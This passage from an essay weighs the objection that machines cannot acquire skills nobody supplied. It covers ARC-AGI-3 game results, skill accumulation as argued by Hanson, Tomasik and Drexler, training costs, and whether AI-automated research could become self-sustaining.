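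Saved notes can help a model improve without changing its weights. In Agno's tests, GPT-5.6 completed 180 of the 183 public levels in 9,422 moves on a "cold" run, presumably one without notes from earlier play. On the best of three "warm" runs, it completed all 183 in 7,189 moves, about a quarter fewer. Another warm run completed only 179 levels and scored slightly lower than the cold one, so the benefit wasn't reliable. Because every run used the same games, the result is also closer to practice than to accumulating different skills.

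A model can also store skills as programs. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and one to predict where patrols would go. This resembles the "skill acquisition module" that a reader of Armstrong's post imagined. If someone keeps the files, the model still has the skill the next day, even though its weights haven't changed.

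Notes and programs can hold only what a model can put into words or code. A good driver's sense that another car is about to pull out would be hard to write down. Notes also take up room in the context, and the model has to find the right one when it needs it, whereas a person who has learned to drive doesn't have to look anything up.

### What is left of the objection

People who defend the objection can accept all these results and still have a good case. ARC-AGI-3's games make learning unusually easy. The same move always has the same effect, finishing a level confirms that the player has understood the goal, and a player can restart a level after a mistake. The foundation cautions that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence at a human level. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had nothing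 to confirm that they had understood the goal, and they did badly. Those agents ran on models older than Astra, so newer ones may do better, but defenders of the objection would expect this contrast.

They can also argue that the important learning still happens in people, who decided that models should practise exploring, built the practice games and chose what to reward. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper makes the related claim that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the area. The claim about people seems too strong, since a person who knows no chemistry can't reason well about chemical reactions either. But that person can decide to learn chemistry and remember some of it a year later.

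The critics' best reply is that defenders of the objection keep changing what counts as a supplied skill. If learning to explore counts, then evolution and teachers supplied it to people, and the first premise no longer separates people from machines. Critics can add that the objection's predictions have been poor. In March a defender could have pointed to scores below 1% as proof that machines can't learn an unfamiliar game. By September the best model needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on almost every level, and OpenAI published a statement with the release in which Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, praised how efficiently the model learned new environments. Much of the earlier failure came from software that deleted the model's reasoning.

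The critics seem right about the first premise. A machine can now learn to win a game that nobody taught it, so it isn't limited to supplied skills unless those skills include the general ability to learn. The defenders seem right that this has been shown mainly where feedback is clear and mistakes do little harm, and that lasting skill still depends on someone saving the notes or retraining the model. Their claim is narrower than the original objection, and it doesn't assume that machines lack a single ingredient called general intelligence.

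It still covers a lot of human activity. A teacher of six-year-olds may not find out for months whether a way of explaining subtraction has worked. They can't restart the lesson when it goes wrong, and they have to retain what they learn from it until the following September, when they meet a different class.

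## Adding skills without general intelligence

Even if the objection is right and a machine never acquires a skill that nobody gave it, people would keep their advantage only until somebody supplied the missing skills. How long that takes depends on how many are missing, how much each one would cost to develop, and whether anyone has a reason to pay for it.

The number of missing skills can be a poor guide to how often a machine will fail, because some skills are needed far more often than others. Suppose an activity involves 10,000 kinds of situation that each require a different skill. The second most common situation comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A machine with the 100 most useful skills can then handle 53% of cases, and one with the 1,000 most useful can handle 76%. Handling the remaining 24% takes the other 9,000 skills. If people judge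 the activity by average performance, the machine may win long before its builders have added all of these, whereas a weakest-link rule requires all 10,000.

### The case for accumulation

Hanson's 1997 post gives an economic reason to expect builders to add skills one at a time. He argued that breadth is worth less than it seems, since people already have more of it than they can use. They can learn a wide variety of things, yet many spend all day on one narrow task and complain about it. A broad program also runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain, and Hanson assumed that its builders would have to write down all the common sense that people take for granted. So he thought people might go on doing the most general reasoning while computers did the routine work, and that the boundary between them might move slowly. People would also get better at general tasks, partly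 by learning to use computers.

Language models have weakened part of this argument, because training on text gave them a great deal of common sense at once, without anyone having to write it down. The point about running costs holds up better, since a calculator still multiplies more cheaply and reliably than a language model.

Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, denies that general intelligence needs a full set of crucial components before any of it works. Evolution has trouble producing systems that work only when complete, so he thinks human intelligence probably developed gradually and that people can build machine intelligence gradually too. Where a component is missing, human help or a narrow program can fill the gap until someone finds a more general solution.

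Tomasik used reading as an example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that an AI might improve dramatically once it could read the internet with understanding. Tomasik replied that before any program could read like a ten-year-old, an earlier one would have read like a six-year-old, and its builders would already have fed it the internet. The history of language models supports his argument, because developers trained them on huge amounts of web text when they still understood it badly.

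The argument from evolution is a weaker guide to whether machines or people win. An early brain only had to help an animal survive, but a machine with some of the sub-skills has to compete with a person who has all of them. If performance is the product of the sub-skills, one missing sub-skill can still ruin the result.

But a few people can supply the skill the machines lack. If each machine does one worker's job and needs a person 2% of the time, one person can look after up to 50 machines, though fewer in practice because several machines will sometimes need help at once. Most of the workers would still lose their jobs, even though the machines never learned the missing skill.

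Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, takes the idea of accumulating skills furthest. He describes a large collection of AI *services*, each of which performs one kind of task, such as translation or coordinating other services. Together they could do everything a single general machine would do, provided that builders can work out how to connect them. He pictures the range of possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. When no tile covers a task, a broader training service can make one. This is slow and takes data and computing the first time, but everyone can then use the new tile. If the training service fails, systems that do AI research are a further backstop.

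This picture still requires general intelligence in the acquisition sense, but moves it from the individual machine to the process that makes new machines. Drexler (2019) accepts this in the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, writing that "Automated service development is general intelligence". As long as people develop the services, the general intelligence is theirs.

### What each skill costs

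For some years, models became fairly good at many tasks at once because their training text happened to cover many subjects. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones argues that this gave a misleading impression of how AI would progress. He thinks the next gains have to come mainly from reinforcement learning, which requires tasks with right and wrong answers. Such tasks are rarer than text and cost more to make, and a model learning plumbing needs very different practice from one learning actuarial work.

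Experts rely heavily on *tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people reveal in practice but don't put into words. Hugh-Jones asks whether a good lawyer's tacit skills would help a model become a good doctor, or whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would carry over to Bristol. People spend years specialising, so he expects AI to master areas of expertise slowly, one after another. Even a machine that reasoned better than any human would have to learn each job.

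His evidence is mostly this comparison with people, and the results for machines are mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, practice at combining skills carried over to a different task, but only because the model already had the individual skills that task required. GPT-6 Astra improved sharply on unfamiliar games but showed no overall gain on a broad index of tests.

Drexler also doubted that training a single system on everything would work well, because transferring skills was difficult even between similar video games. He proposed training components that many systems could share. For example, a car rarely encounters a child chasing a ball, but it could use a model of children's behaviour that another system had learned in a playground, where this is common.

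Poor transfer also matters less if machines have to learn each skill only once. Every child has to learn arithmetic from scratch, which by Drexler's estimate takes humanity millions of person-years every year, but a machine can download a skill that another machine has learned. Machines can also pool their experience. If 1,000 cars share what they learn, and their maker promptly fixes each new kind of error, any one car has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that makes a given kind of error. This depends on the fix working, and Waymo's school bus update may not have worked.

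Because a trained model can be copied, the number of people who need a skill matters as much as the cost of training it. Suppose it costs $2 million to create practice tasks for a job and train a model on them. If 100,000 people do the job, that is $20 per worker. If only 40 people need the skill, such as knowing how planning works in Leeds, it is $50,000 per worker, and a new planner who learns from colleagues may be cheaper. On this reasoning, people should keep their advantage longest in work that is specific to a small place or a small firm. A hedge fund is a likely exception, because it may have only 40 traders but can easily afford $2 million.

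The $2 million figure is invented. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found few estimates of what AI companies spend on data, though they suggest that someone could piece together partial ones from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. They also describe a disagreement about how much data matters. On one view, most apparent progress in algorithms is really better data, so a shortage of good data could hold AI back. On the other, most progress in algorithms comes from getting more out of the same data, and a shortage is unlikely.

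The cost of adding a skill may also fall. Reinforcement learning takes place in *training environments*, which are simulated workplaces, games or sets of problems where a model can practise and receive a score. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and that AI systems could help design them, in which case machines would do some of the work of adding skills.

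### Tools that improve tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this possibility in a long series of blog posts in 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which repeatedly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers in roughly this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson didn't think the team had missed a few key ideas, but he thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

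Yudkowsky thought the difference was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped people design the next tools, but those people had the same brains as before. An AI that improved AI would improve the designer. It could then produce new skills faster than people could add them by hand, so the number of skills needed would no longer protect anyone.

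Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on past success any more than human teams with tools do. In a later post that Tomasik quotes, he added that a project much better at learning would have to be much better at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning". This applies the composite-skill model to learning itself. If Hanson is right, a general ability to learn consists of many separate skills, so nobody can supply it all at once.

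The disagreement is partly about how fast AI would improve. Tomasik contrasts steady progress, in which people improve AI by a constant amount each year, with exponential progress, in which AI improves itself at a rate proportional to its ability. Suppose two machines start with ten skills each. People add 100 skills a year to the first, while the second improves itself and has 10 × e^(kt) skills after t years. In this model, the second machine always overtakes the first eventually, but it takes less than four years if k is 1 and 28 years if k is 0.2.

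Tomasik also doubts that progress must speed up once machines take over the work of improving AI. Today people improve systems less intelligent than themselves, which he expects to be easier than improving something equally intelligent.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR counted 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster, The Decoder reports. The average insight made training 4.4% faster, much as Hanson would have expected. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours and $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that failed, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It then had six AI models try to improve on the record of March 2026 with up to $10,000 to spend, which at the human rate would pay for a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

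*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers say that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Once those apples are gone, the same robot adds little by working longer, but a taller robot could reach higher. Small insights therefore don't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario. If most of the work is trying ideas that fail, a company with enough computing power for the experiments can run thousands of copies of an agent to test more ideas.

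### When the activity is AI research

AI research has its own sub-skills, such as programming, running experiments, choosing questions and judging results. It produces new machine skills, so a machine that does it well adds to what other machines can do.

A system can help with research without improving itself in a strong sense. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines *recursive gain* as a case in which a system helps build the next one, which then needs less work to make a similar advance or makes a bigger advance with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Faster progress isn't enough to show that they do, because a company that doubles its staff may release better models sooner even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

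The share of research that machines do has grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until about 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so it is not an independent measurement.

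The share of the work that machines do also differs from how much they speed it up. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people have to spend a lot of time checking the results.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such gains are large enough to feed on themselves. They ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Their estimate involves three steps:

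1. *Efficiency* measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, while the researchers and computing devoted to improving it have also roughly tripled. So each doubling of efficiency requires about twice as much research effort to keep up the pace.
2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, by about 4.5 points.
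3. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort. That works out at roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

One estimate is that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

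This result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But in one estimate they review, efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, this lowers the threshold from 15% to under 8%, so 9% would be enough. They also believe the gain per point has been rising, and two of them write in a METR research note (2026) that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

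An acceleration could also stall, for the same reason that a missing sub-skill holds back a whole activity. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it 100 times more efficient, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further work on that process then achieves almost nothing until someone improves the other. Some processes also have a limit to how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

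### Does automated research answer the objection?

Drexler argued that AI would eventually automate AI research because it would eventually automate all human tasks, including the remaining research tasks. The conclusion follows, but people who think machines can't acquire missing skills will reject the premise that AI will automate all human tasks. Drexler expected research to depend on human insight for some time. In 2019, people still had to define which designs an automated search could consider.

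Suppose a research system succeeds anyway. It detects that a company's cars can't follow an officer's hand signals, builds practice tasks, trains a better model and installs it in every car. The machines together would have learned the skill without a person supplying it, so the objection would be false of the whole system, though still true of each car. Hogan worked out what a police traffic break was while he was driving towards it. A car that has to wait for a new model can't do that, so the objection would still apply the first time a car encountered an officer giving hand signals.

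The research system must also recognise that a skill is missing and check whether the new model has it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the *broad* ones that matter for the rest of the economy. They think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that machines can check easily, such as software, mathematics and games. Models also show signs of progress in research judgement. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the agents behind the two rejected papers did worst at choosing what to test.

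If machines can automate only research whose results are easy to check, the objection becomes that they lack a way to test some skills. A research system could add skills that have a clear test and still have no good way to train a teacher of six-year-olds, because it wouldn't know which lessons had worked. People would then need to supply a test for good teaching, but not the skill itself.

The objection would also rest on far fewer skills once machines did most AI research. While people add skills by hand, each missing skill in each job protects some worker until a builder adds it. When machines do most of the research, filling many of those gaps depends on the parts of research that still require people, and a builder who automates those parts gives machines a way to fill the other gaps.

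Narrow progress could also lead to broader abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples and update their weights during use. Models trained with that method could acquire skills nobody had given them, even if the system that discovered it learned poorly outside its own field.
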